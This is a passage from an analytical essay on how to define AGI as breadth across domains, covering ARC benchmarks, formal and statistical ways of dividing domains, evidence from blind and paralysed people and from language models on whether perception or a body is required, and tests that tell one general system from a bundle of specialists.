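Nobody disputes that the users of the chair could tell shapes apart and locate objects but could not detect colour or fine detail. An examiner can record those abilities without deciding whether to call them sight. This amounts to adopting Grice's first criterion, the properties detected, which anyone can test. But it produces a long list of small abilities (shape, colour, distance, pitch, texture) instead of a few familiar senses, and someone still has to group them.

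### Whether the ARC puzzles are visual

The same dispute affects the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known AI test that François Chollet released in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. An unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow" or "move the blue block until it hits a wall", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

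People see the puzzles as pictures, but a program can receive them as text, because the puzzle files store each grid as rows of digits that stand for colours. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, raised this difference when OpenAI's o3 model greatly improved on earlier scores. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (early 2025), he suggests that ARC may only be measuring how well a model recognises images, since earlier language models solved similar problems with high accuracy when given text descriptions of the grids. If the format changes the score this much, part of the difficulty was in perceiving the grid rather than finding the rule.

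Later results make it harder still to classify the puzzles as vision, because the systems approach them as programming exercises. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes language-model agents that write and test short programs to transform one grid into the other. They scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for the simplest rules that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time each.

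One can reply that the digits preserve the layout of the grid. A solver still has to find shapes, symmetries and neighbours, as the people in Bach-y-Rita's chair did through their backs. If domains are defined by the properties detected, ARC tests the same domain in either format, and "spatial reasoning" describes it better than "vision" or "text". ARC tests vision in people and text in many machines if domains are defined by format or stimulus. An examiner who lists ARC under vision should at least require the system to work from an image.

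The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games, and that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. The model turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them, which again looks more like programming than seeing.

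Current ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the software around the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in December 2026 when an adapter let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3 percent in the standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2 percent. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier OpenAI model did three times as well once it kept its past reasoning and condensed long histories. These changes improved the model's memory, not its vision, so the benchmark does not measure vision alone. One score can reflect several domains, and the domain that holds a system back can differ from one system or setup to the next.

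ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to the whole series, telling Science News that nothing about ARC is general because it is "so specific and weird". However the domains are divided, a breadth definition would count ARC's puzzles as one domain at most, so a high score on them does not show breadth.

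### The relativity of generality

The angle from which these examples approach the problem is informal. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove that generality always depends on a choice of tasks. Majumdar defines a task as an environment together with a way of scoring what happens in it. A distribution, written μ, gives each task a probability, namely how likely an examiner is to draw it. A budget B limits computation, memory, samples, time and the use of tools. An agent counts as an AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution, a scoring method and a budget, provided that it satisfies nine conditions. The main one is breadth:

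P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task drawn from μ

The agent must reach the pass mark θ on nearly all the tasks an examiner might draw, with a failure rate of at most δ. The other conditions cover matters such as learning within a task, transfer, robustness, tool use and obeying constraints.

The central theorem is that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses one task the agent does well and one it does badly, with the pass mark set between the two scores. The agent then passes under a distribution that always draws the first task and fails under one that always draws the second.

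This proof is valid for the breadth condition but not very informative, because a distribution with a single task has no breadth. The five-job system shows that even sensible distributions can disagree. Suppose it does everything well except name objects, and that the examiner weights all domains equally and all jobs within a domain equally. Object naming then makes up 11 percent of the test if we divide domains by input format, 17 percent by physical stimulus and 50 percent by subject matter. If the permitted failure rate is 15 percent, the same system passes under the first division and fails under the other two.

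Majumdar rules out a neutral distribution that treats all possible tasks alike, using "no free lunch" results from learning theory. These results show that every learning method does equally well on average over all possible problems, including problems with no pattern to learn. Requiring success under every distribution doesn't work either. One possible distribution contains only the agent's worst task, so the agent would have to pass every task, which no human could do.

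A second theorem shows that a pass can be fragile. If there is any task the agent fails, an examiner can make it fail overall by mixing enough of that task into the test. Majumdar calls the necessary change "arbitrarily small", but the proof only covers changes larger than the permitted failure rate. The change needed depends on how far the agent's failure rate is below the permitted rate, so fragility is a serious problem for borderline verdicts but a minor one for clear ones. Let f be the agent's failure rate under the original distribution. If the examiner replaces a share η of the test with a task the agent fails, its failure rate rises to f + η(1 − f). With a permitted rate of 5 percent, an agent that never failed before can tolerate a replacement of up to 5 percent, and one that failed 3 percent of the time can tolerate about 2 percent. Only an agent exactly at the limit would fail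 after any change.

Majumdar also argues that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI from its code alone. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to programs that may run forever. It does not prevent testing, because an examiner with a finite set of tasks and a fixed budget can run the agent and look at the results.

None of these results refutes a definition with an explicit distribution. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is incomplete unless it specifies a distribution or a limited class of distributions, and the paper's formal definition meets this requirement. The results do expose a gap in the working definition, though. It includes a list of domains D and a performance p(S, d, R) in each, but p has no value until someone specifies which tasks make up domain d and how often each occurs. The same system could pass a vision test made up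 of street signs and fail one made up of rare birds. Anyone who states the definition therefore has to publish the tasks as well as the names of the domains.

A good theory of generality might tell us which distribution to choose, but nobody has one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares admit this in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are confident that generality is real and comes in degrees. Humans have more of it than fruit flies, and the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, a method that also learned chess and Atari games, has more than Deep Blue. But they write that there is no "mature formal theory" of generality, and that they can't quantify challenges and environments well enough to turn their informal account into a definition. The admission carries some weight because their warnings about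 AI rely on the concept. Without such a theory, anyone who wants to count domains now has to settle for a workable rule.

### Dividing by how scores vary together

One such rule comes from the statistics of intelligence testing. Researchers give many tasks to many test takers and see which scores rise and fall together. Reading typed text and reading street signs belong to one domain if nearly everyone who does the first well also does the second well, and to two domains if skill at one does not help predict skill at the other. Test data would then set the boundaries between domains, without anyone having to decide what vision is.

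But the number of domains we find depends on which models we test. Suppose four general-purpose models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent on reading, and the same on transcribing speech. The scores correlate perfectly, so we count the two tasks as one domain. Now add two specialist transcribers that score 90 percent on speech and 0 on reading, and two specialist readers with the opposite scores. The correlation falls from 1 to about −0.6, so we count two domains, although the tasks haven't changed.

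Larger models trained on more data tend to improve at many things at once, so a sample of language models will suggest fewer domains than a sample that includes specialist programs. Easy tests are also a problem, because when every system scores close to 100 percent, there is little variation to correlate. Testing for statistical independence can show that a proposed division is unhelpful for a certain group of systems, but it can't supply a division that holds for all systems.

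### Dividing by what a learner must learn afresh

Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. They compare Alice, who memorises the route to each shop in a new town, with Beth, who studies a map. Alice must learn every new route separately, while Beth can work out most of them from the map. This suggests drawing the boundary between two domains where learning from one stops helping in the other.

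One can measure this with transfer. Let n(b) be the number of examples a learner needs to become competent at task b from scratch, and n(b|a) the number it needs after learning task a. The saving is

s(a→b) = 1 − n(b|a) / n(b)

If a learner needs 10,000 examples to learn to read street signs from scratch but only 1,000 after learning to read typed text, the saving is 0.9. If learning to read typed text reduces the number of examples needed for naming objects only from 10,000 to 9,500, the saving is 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, reading street signs and reading typed text count as one domain, and naming objects counts as another.

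This rule is the closest to what people mean when they call a machine narrow, and it can reveal boundaries between tasks that we ordinarily group under one name. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports a proposal to divide spatial tasks by scale into centimetres, metres and kilometres, because agents trained at one scale fail at another. For example, practice at surgical stitching does not prepare an agent to plan a city. "Spatial ability" could therefore be three domains.

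But savings don't always produce tidy groups. Reading street signs may share a lot with reading typed text, because both involve words, and a lot with naming objects, because both involve images, while reading typed text and naming objects share almost nothing. Reading street signs then belongs with each of the other two tasks, though those two don't belong together. Savings can also be lopsided, when learning one task helps with another much more than the reverse.

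A more serious difficulty is that the boundaries depend on the learner, and a better learner has fewer of them. A machine that could apply everything it knew to every new problem would have a single domain, so it would fail any test that required three. To avoid this, the examiner has to set the boundaries by how much earlier learning helps a fixed reference learner, and use them for everyone. Humans are an obvious choice. A child who already speaks a language still takes years to learn to read it, so speech and reading would be separate domains. A literate adult reads street signs without further lessons, so typed and photographed text would be one domain. A different reference learner would give different boundaries, but at least others could inspect the choice.

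### Replacing the count with a graded measure

Some researchers avoid an exact count by using levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want regulators to be able to describe how general an AI agent is, and they propose five levels above zero:

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one specific task, such as a single game |
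| G.2 | Master a group of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Work in several task domains that need different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creativity |
| G.4 | Work in most human cognitive task domains |
| G.5 | Do the whole range of human cognitive tasks |

The lowest levels are easy to apply. A chess engine is at G.1, and a program that learned several board games would be at G.2. A policymaker may not need finer distinctions. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define "task domain", so the problem of separating domains returns at G.3 and becomes severe at G.4, because nobody can tell whether an agent covers most domains without counting them. Dividing language into twenty domains and leaving mathematics as one would make it much easier for a language model to reach a majority. The levels also cover only cognitive tasks. A text-only chatbot that handles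 language, logic and creative writing reaches at least G.3 with a single modality, while a mouse would get little credit for climbing and finding food. The scale therefore measures intellectual range reasonably well, but it is a poor substitute for a measure of perception and action.

Ecologists have a different solution, which keeps a number but makes it less sensitive to the lines. They want to measure the diversity of a forest without treating two nearly identical beetles as if they were a beetle and an owl. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold (2012) proposed a family of measures that take account of how similar the species are. For n domains of equal weight, one of these measures is

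effective number = n² / (sum of the similarities between all pairs)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. The sum counts each pair in both directions and includes each domain paired with itself, with a similarity of 1. If the five jobs have nothing in common, the sum is 5 and the effective number is 25/5 = 5. If they are all the same, the sum is 25 and the effective number is 1. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between typed text and street signs, 0.8 between recorded speech and spectrograms, and 0 for every other pair. The sum is then 8.2, and the effective number is about 3.0. Adding a sixth job that is an exact copy of reading typed text would raise an ordinary count by one, but it would lower the effective number slightly, to about 2.8.

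This fits Macpherson's picture of the senses as positions in a space, and it removes most of the incentive to split domains to improve a score. The similarities could be estimated from a reference learner's savings, averaged over both directions, but nobody has measured these savings for a wide range of tasks. Until someone does, the effective number would look more precise than it is.

### A fixed list, tested against its rivals

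The remaining option is to use a fixed list of domains. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, take ten abilities from research on human intelligence. The boundaries in such a list are partly arbitrary, but two examiners who use it will get the same answer, which the other methods cannot yet ensure. The list should assign every task to one domain and state how often each task occurs. Whoever writes the list should finish it before seeing how particular systems perform, so that they cannot divide the domains to favour one system.

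They can then make the verdict less arbitrary by checking it against other reasonable divisions, such as physical stimulus, subject matter and human learning effort. This follows Majumdar's suggestion that a claim may name a limited class of distributions instead of a single one. An ordinary adult will pass under almost any of these divisions and a chess engine will fail under all of them, so the choice doesn't affect the clear cases. It does affect the five-job system. With k at three, that system has enough domains if they are divided by input format or physical stimulus but too few if they are divided by subject matter, and an honest examiner would report both results.

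## Deciding whether sight, hearing or a body is required

A fixed list of domains leaves open whether any of them is compulsory. When people say that a general system has to perceive and act in the world, they may mean any of three things:

- The particular-sense claim is that a general system needs one specific sense, usually sight.
- The several-senses claim is that it needs more than one sense, but no particular one.
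- The body claim is that it needs a body it can move.

In the working definition, the particular-sense claim requires vision and the body claim requires movement. The several-senses claim only rules out a system whose competence depends on a single kind of input. An ordinary adult satisfies all three, so to distinguish the claims we need to consider people who lack a sense or can't move, and an imaginary machine that only reads and writes.

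### Blindness, deafness and paralysis

People born blind hold jobs, raise children and find their way around unfamiliar cities. Nobody would call their intelligence narrow, so general intelligence does not require sight, and deaf people show the same for hearing. Ian Waterman's case suggests that it does not require touch either. In 1971 an illness destroyed almost all of his sense of touch and limb position below the neck, and he taught himself to walk again by watching his legs.

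None of this refutes the claim that several senses are required, since a blind person still hears, touches and moves. Even deafblind people have more than one sense. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language from words her teacher spelled into her hand, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. On a list of language, vision, sound and movement, Keller scores two and fails a test that requires three, because the list wrongly omits touch.

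Cases of paralysis help test the claim that general intelligence requires a body. After a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid. He dictated a memoir by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. A defender of the claim can reply that Bauby had moved freely for 43 years, so his case shows only that a mind can stay general with almost no movement, and leaves open whether it can become general that way. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, make this reply less convincing. Some never crawl or walk, yet their intelligence is usually normal. But they still move their eyes and faces, and often their hands. We can't learn from human cases whether a mind could become general with no movement at all.

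Bauby also exposes a problem in the working definition, which requires a system to perceive and act in each domain. If acting in vision means reaching for what one sees, Bauby failed. If any informative response counts, he passed, because he could describe a visitor's face. The lenient reading is better, since the strict one would call Bauby narrow. However, it also gives credit for vision and sound to a chatbot that accepts photographs and recordings but answers only in text. With touch on the list and the lenient reading of "act", the cases come out as follows:

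| | Language | Vision | Sound | Touch | Movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person born blind | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Person born deaf | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Helen Keller | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Bauby after the stroke | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Chatbot with image and audio input | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Reasoner that only reads and writes | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |

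If k is three, only the text-only reasoner fails. Many people would call it general if it could prove theorems, diagnose illnesses from written descriptions and plan kitchen renovations, all by exchanging text. No human case settles whether they would be right, because every human reasoner has had other senses.

### The argument that AGI needs a body

This dispute is older than language models. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a system for manipulating symbols "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If so, the text-only reasoner could have everything it needs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed. As Lassiter and Bent recount, he held that intelligence is situated in the world and develops through interaction with it. He favoured agents that react directly to what they sense, without an internal model of the world. These agents could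 not adapt to situations their designers had not foreseen, and many researchers went on to combine the two approaches.

In their position essay *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that AGI requires a body, against the view that language models alone could become AGI. They first argue that people want general-purpose robots, and that an AGI that could not run one would be much less useful. They then consider the objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics, while AGI concerns only high-level learning, planning and reasoning. They reply that vision and language could be excluded in the same way, although most researchers count both as parts of AI. Only abstract reasoning would remain, and decades of early AI research showed that such abstractions leave out much of what makes real problems hard.

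The reply works against anyone who dismisses movement as peripheral but insists on vision. It supports putting movement on the list, but not requiring it of every system. If movement, vision and language have equal standing, and people can lack sight without being narrow, that suggests a system could lack movement without being narrow too.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that planning depends on a body. Whether a route is feasible depends on the overhead clearance and how much weight the floor can bear, so a child-sized robot and one the size of a truck would need different plans. This is true, but it only shows that a planner must know about the body that will carry out the plan. A dispatcher who has never driven a truck can still route one around low bridges if someone supplies the heights.

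Their argument about language is a stronger objection to the text-only reasoner. A sentence gives one interpretation of a scene and leaves out most of the detail. "A room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, but how messy the room is remains a matter of degree and opinion. If someone asks whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, any explanation eventually relies on people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm. The reasoner could learn this from their reports, so the experience has to come from some body, but not necessarily the reasoner's own. Whether such reports contain enough detail is an empirical question.

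Finally, Tan and Jaiswal argue that most discerning researchers will not be fully convinced that a system is an AGI until it has operated a robot for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. The real world changes constantly and never repeats exactly, so a robot must sense, decide and act without pause. Young children do this without anyone rebooting or redesigning them, though they know far less than a language model. This is the essay's best argument, but it concerns what would convince people. A long robot trial could be excellent evidence of generality without being the only possible evidence.

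### Physical ability as an addition

By contrast, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not a precondition for AGI. The paper does treat some other abilities as preconditions, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. Its main reason for not requiring physical tasks is that most definitions of AGI don't require them either. One exception it mentions is a test proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which includes working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen and so requires a robot.

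Morris and colleagues also observe that physical abilities lag behind other abilities in AI. That is a poor reason to leave physical abilities out of a definition, since a definition should not depend on what engineers currently find difficult. A stronger reason is their principle of judging what a system can do, not how it does it. They accept that a system may need experience in the physical world to acquire the knowledge for some cognitive tasks. If so, a body would be part of the route to AGI. An examiner could still test the knowledge without asking where it came from, and should give the same mark to a system that acquired it from text.

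Their position fits a breadth definition that lists movement as optional. But their framework counts non-physical tasks instead of senses, so the text-only reasoner could qualify under it and still fail a breadth definition.

### What people born blind know about colour

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who had heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat it while believing that "yellow" meant a texture. Colour is a good test of what language can convey because only sight detects it. Shape and size are less useful tests because blind people can learn them by touch, as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) points out.

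Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours 60 manufactured objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, many colours would help one object do its job but would be useless or distracting on the other. The researchers used 40 of the sighted people as a reference group and measured how closely everyone else's estimates matched that group's average. The average correlation was 0.72 for the other sighted people and 0.59 for the blind people, where 1 means the same ranking of objects and 0 means no relation. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Blind participants often explained their answers by the maker's purpose, such as using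 bright colours to catch a child's attention.

Blind people can reason about appearances they have never seen, including those of unfamiliar things. Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society, describes earlier work in which blind people drew conclusions about the colours of new objects from their category alone.

Arbitrary facts are harder to learn this way. Hauptman and colleagues cite a study in which all the sighted participants but only half the blind ones called bananas yellow and polar bears white. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that patterns in word use carry a lot of visual knowledge, while Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argue that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. People rarely mention what everyone can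 see. Small language models may call bananas green because writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual, according to work that Hauptman and colleagues attribute to Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*.

Blind people's knowledge also differs from sighted people's in its fine detail and in how they use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reviews a study in which both groups agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them. A preregistered experiment, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), found the largest differences for animals, which people mostly know by sight. When participants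 conveyed words through silent gestures, blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or fixed to handle, but about as many for objects they could pick up.

There is less research on deafness. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) reviews work on deaf and blind people and concludes that adults in both groups have rich knowledge of words for what they can't perceive.

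These studies give some support to defenders of the text-only reasoner, because people can acquire a good deal of visual knowledge without vision. But the participants had touched, heard and moved among objects all their lives. They may understand what a storybook is for partly because they have held one. The studies show that language and the other senses together can largely replace sight, but they don't show that language alone can replace every sense.

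### What language models learn about sensation

Language models allow a purer test of whether perception is required. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) describes one way to compare a text-only system with one that has had perceptual training, which is to give both the same language tasks. If the results don't differ, there is little basis for saying that perception matters to those tasks.

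Hauptman and colleagues put their colour questions to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. Its estimates had an average correlation of about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. But in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) classify GPT-4 as a model that also learned from images. A model that accepts only text during a test may still have been trained on pictures, so the result is not good evidence that text alone carries knowledge of colour.

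Xu and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words as thousands of people had done for earlier studies. Some ratings covered non-sensory qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Others covered the senses ("How much do you experience 'flower' by smelling?") or movement. For each rating and model, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no such shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for the non-sensory ratings, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of the sensory and movement comparisons without a shortfall involved GPT-4. The models that had learned from images came closer to people on visual ratings, but they also differed from the text-only models in other ways, so images may not explain the whole improvement.

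Part of the gap may come from how models use what they have learned. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained the small model GPT-4o mini further on human ratings of words. The correlation between the model's and people's judgments of how close words are in sensory and motor character rose from 0.192 to 0.724. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved on English words and on movement, so it had learned more than the individual answers. But training on similar material in a question-and-answer format barely improved the ratings. GPT-4o mini accepts images, yet before the extra training its visual ratings correlated slightly negatively with people's, so access to images evidently doesn't guarantee humanlike answers about what things look like.

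*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found a similar difference between having knowledge and using it. The researchers gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind. People tend to answer with feelings and experiences, while the models gave more word associations and fewer emotions. The kinds of property the best model produced for each word had a correlation of 0.38 with those people produced, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. A second experiment with different words gave 0.37 against 0.92. The gap shrank to about 0.1 when the models instead rated words on sensory, emotional and social scales. Larger models did better on the ratings but not on the free answers, where training on images did not close the gap either.

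These results show that current models describe the world differently from people. They are weaker evidence that the models are less competent, because the researchers scored similarity to human answers rather than success at a task. An examiner testing whether a text-only system understands kitchens should ask it to solve problems about kitchens.

### Whether text and image models converge

A bolder argument for the text-only reasoner is that the choice of sense hardly matters. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, whether they learn from text, images or sound. If this is right, a capable enough text-only system would represent the world in much the same way as one that sees.

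The main test uses pairs of images and captions. A vision model encodes the images as lists of numbers, and a separately trained language model encodes the captions. For each pair i, the researchers find the k images closest to its image and the k captions closest to its caption, and count how many pairs appear in both groups:

score(i) = (number of shared neighbours) / k

Here k is the number of neighbours, not the number of required domains. If k is 10 and three neighbours match, the score is 0.3. The researchers then average the scores over all pairs. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia with k set to 10, so chance alone would give about 0.01. They found that stronger language models scored higher when compared with vision models.

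*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is there. In a large one, the vision model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. That is still far above chance, but two vision models or two language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. Agreement between text and images stayed stable only when the researchers enlarged the neighbourhoods along with the collection, which tests for broad categories. The same pattern held for text with audio and text with video. Recent language models also stopped following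 the trend when the researchers ranked them by reasoning and knowledge tests.

Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić defend a narrower version of the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). When they corrected the scores for distortions caused by model size, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a sample of about a thousand, "near" neighbours reflect only broad categories.

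Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly blame noisy captions for the trend's failure. They tested 21 language models using careful human descriptions instead of Wikipedia captions. Models that scored higher on a broad knowledge test again agreed better with a vision model, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation was still 0.59 when they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. But skill at arithmetic word problems did not predict agreement. The best pairs of text and image models scored a little over 0.3 for agreement, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues also used only 1,024 pairs at a time, so their results don't answer the objection about fine detail.

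Text seems to give a model much of the broad layout of the visual world but not its finer arrangement. A text-only system may know that photographs of a street and a harbour show different kinds of scene if someone describes them, but it can't examine a photograph it has never received. One could type out the brightness and colour of every pixel as numbers, and Koepke and colleagues concede that this would preserve the information. Whether that counted as sight would depend on what the system could detect, as it does with devices that let blind people feel or hear a camera image.

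### Acting before the situation changes

Every experiment on blind people and language models described here tested judgments about words, objects or pictures, not physical actions such as catching a falling glass. A text-only reasoner might know that glass breaks, estimate how long the fall takes and describe the right movement, but still produce its answer after the glass had hit the floor. Studies of knowledge can't resolve this part of Tan and Jaiswal's argument.

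But if every domain required quick action, the definition would exclude some people too. In 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues reported on a man with advanced motor neurone disease who could no longer reliably control even his eyes. He used electrodes in his brain to spell out sentences at about one letter a minute, including requests for music and messages to his son. He was far too slow to catch anything, but it would be absurd to say that his mind had narrowed. The definition should therefore require speed in movement, where a late response is often a failure, but not in every domain.

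Setting k at three still excludes the text-only reasoner, even if it knows as much about the visible world as a blind person does, and the evidence doesn't require that choice. Someone who wants to know what a system understands could reasonably set k at one and test its knowledge thoroughly, though the result would no longer be a breadth definition. There is good reason to require more than text if the aim is to find out whether a system can cope in a kitchen or a street, where not everything is written down.

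## Checking that it is one general system and not a set of specialists

A box could contain four programs and a switch that sends chess positions to a chess engine, recordings to a speech recogniser, photographs to an image classifier, and foreign text to a translator. The box would handle language, vision and sound, so it would pass a bare count of domains with k set to three, provided that any informative response counts as acting. The chess engine adds a skill but no domain on the sample list. Most people would still call the box four narrow systems.

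The working definition requires the same system to do all the work, without engineers reprogramming it. This doesn't exclude the box, because its owner can call the whole thing one system and nobody reprograms it between tests.

People usually test a system in a few domains to predict how it will do in others, but a set of specialists' success with photographs and recordings doesn't show whether it could learn to steer a forklift. Perhaps we still shouldn't try to exclude such a set, since a customer who only wants the services on the list has no reason to care how they are arranged. In a discussion of *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, a non-technical explainer, one reader suggests that AI may be heading towards many separate services rather than one monolithic AGI.

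Four extra conditions might exclude the box:

- Its domains must share parameters.
- It must handle tasks that combine domains.
- Learning one domain must help it with another.
- It must be able to learn a domain that its makers did not foresee.

### Shared parameters

The box's four programs share no parameters, so the box fails a rule requiring a system to use the same parameters in every domain. But an engineer could get around the rule by merging the programs into one large network whose parts never interact. An examiner would then have to find out how many parameters are active in more than one domain and decide how many are enough.

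Many real systems share some of their parameters. *Towards AGI in Computer Vision* explains that in 2023 the best way to detect or outline objects with high accuracy was to take a strong image-classification network and attach a module designed for that one job. These modules generally did not work for other jobs, such as captioning. Two systems built this way could share most of their parameters and still need an engineer to design a module for each new job.

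Models with internally specialised parts are harder to judge. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a learned switch sends each piece of the input to a few of them. This resembles the box, but the experts and the switch learn together, and every input also passes through shared layers. The experts also do not always divide the work by domain. Mixtral, a language model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each layer and uses two at a time, and its developers found no obvious sign that the experts specialised by subject. Google's LIMoE, which learned from images and text, did develop some experts that handled mostly images and others mostly text.

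Human brains have specialised parts too, which is why a stroke can take away someone's speech and leave their sight intact. A rule that excluded every system with specialised parts would exclude people, so an examiner should treat shared parameters as some evidence of a single general system rather than a requirement.

### Tasks that need two domains at once

Suppose someone shows the box a photograph of a street and asks aloud whether the woman beside the red car is waving. The recogniser transcribes the question and the classifier labels the photograph "street", but nothing in the box connects the question to the photograph.

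Some combined tasks don't distinguish a general system from a set of specialists. Specialists can translate a speech, for instance, if the speech recogniser's transcript is passed to the translator. A better task is one where what the system perceives in one domain changes how it should interpret another. "Put it over there", for example, means little to a listener who can't see where the speaker is pointing.

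Engineers could add a special connection for every combination they expected, but n domains have 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more, which is 11 for four domains and 1,013 for ten. An examiner who picks combinations at random would probably soon find one that nobody had prepared for. Mixture-of-experts models have no special difficulty with unexpected combinations, because their shared layers can combine information from all the inputs.

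However, a system could pass this test without being able to learn. A large enough team could build a fixed machine that combined four domains very well but could never learn a fifth.

### Transfer and unforeseen domains

The share of examples that earlier learning makes unnecessary can help to divide domains, and it also measures the transfer between them. For the box, that share is zero because training the recogniser does not change the classifier. It is also zero for the merged network with separate parts, so transfer is a better test than counting shared parameters. A mixture-of-experts model can pass if its experts or shared layers learn something useful in more than one domain.

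Transfer is hard to measure in a finished system because it happens during training. To measure it, someone has to train another copy with one domain left out, and few people besides the developer can afford to do that for the largest models.

An examiner can instead give the system a domain that is new to it. The box fails this test because it can't learn at all, but its engineers could easily add a script that trains a fresh network whenever unfamiliar data arrives. With enough labelled examples, the script could learn to sort X-rays or predict the weather, even if nobody had planned for those tasks. But the improved box would start from nothing each time, so it would need as much data for its hundredth domain as for its first. An examiner therefore has to measure how much data a system needs, as well as whether it learns.

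### Agents that call tools

A language model that passes chess positions to a chess engine and photographs to an image classifier resembles the box with a more capable switch. It shares no parameters with its tools, and practice with one tool does not improve the others. It can combine domains because it reads every tool's output, but it is limited to what that output contains. If the classifier returns only the word "street", the model can't determine whether the woman in the photograph is waving.

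Forbidding all tools would be unreasonable, since people use calculators and dictionaries. It matters more who adapted the tools to the domain. If the developers supplied a tool for each domain on the test, they did the work that a general system should do. An agent that writes its own program for each new puzzle, as some do on the ARC tests, does part of that work itself. An examiner can remove the tools designed for particular domains, leave general ones such as a programming language, and publish a list of the remaining tools.

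### How Gato turned everything into one sequence

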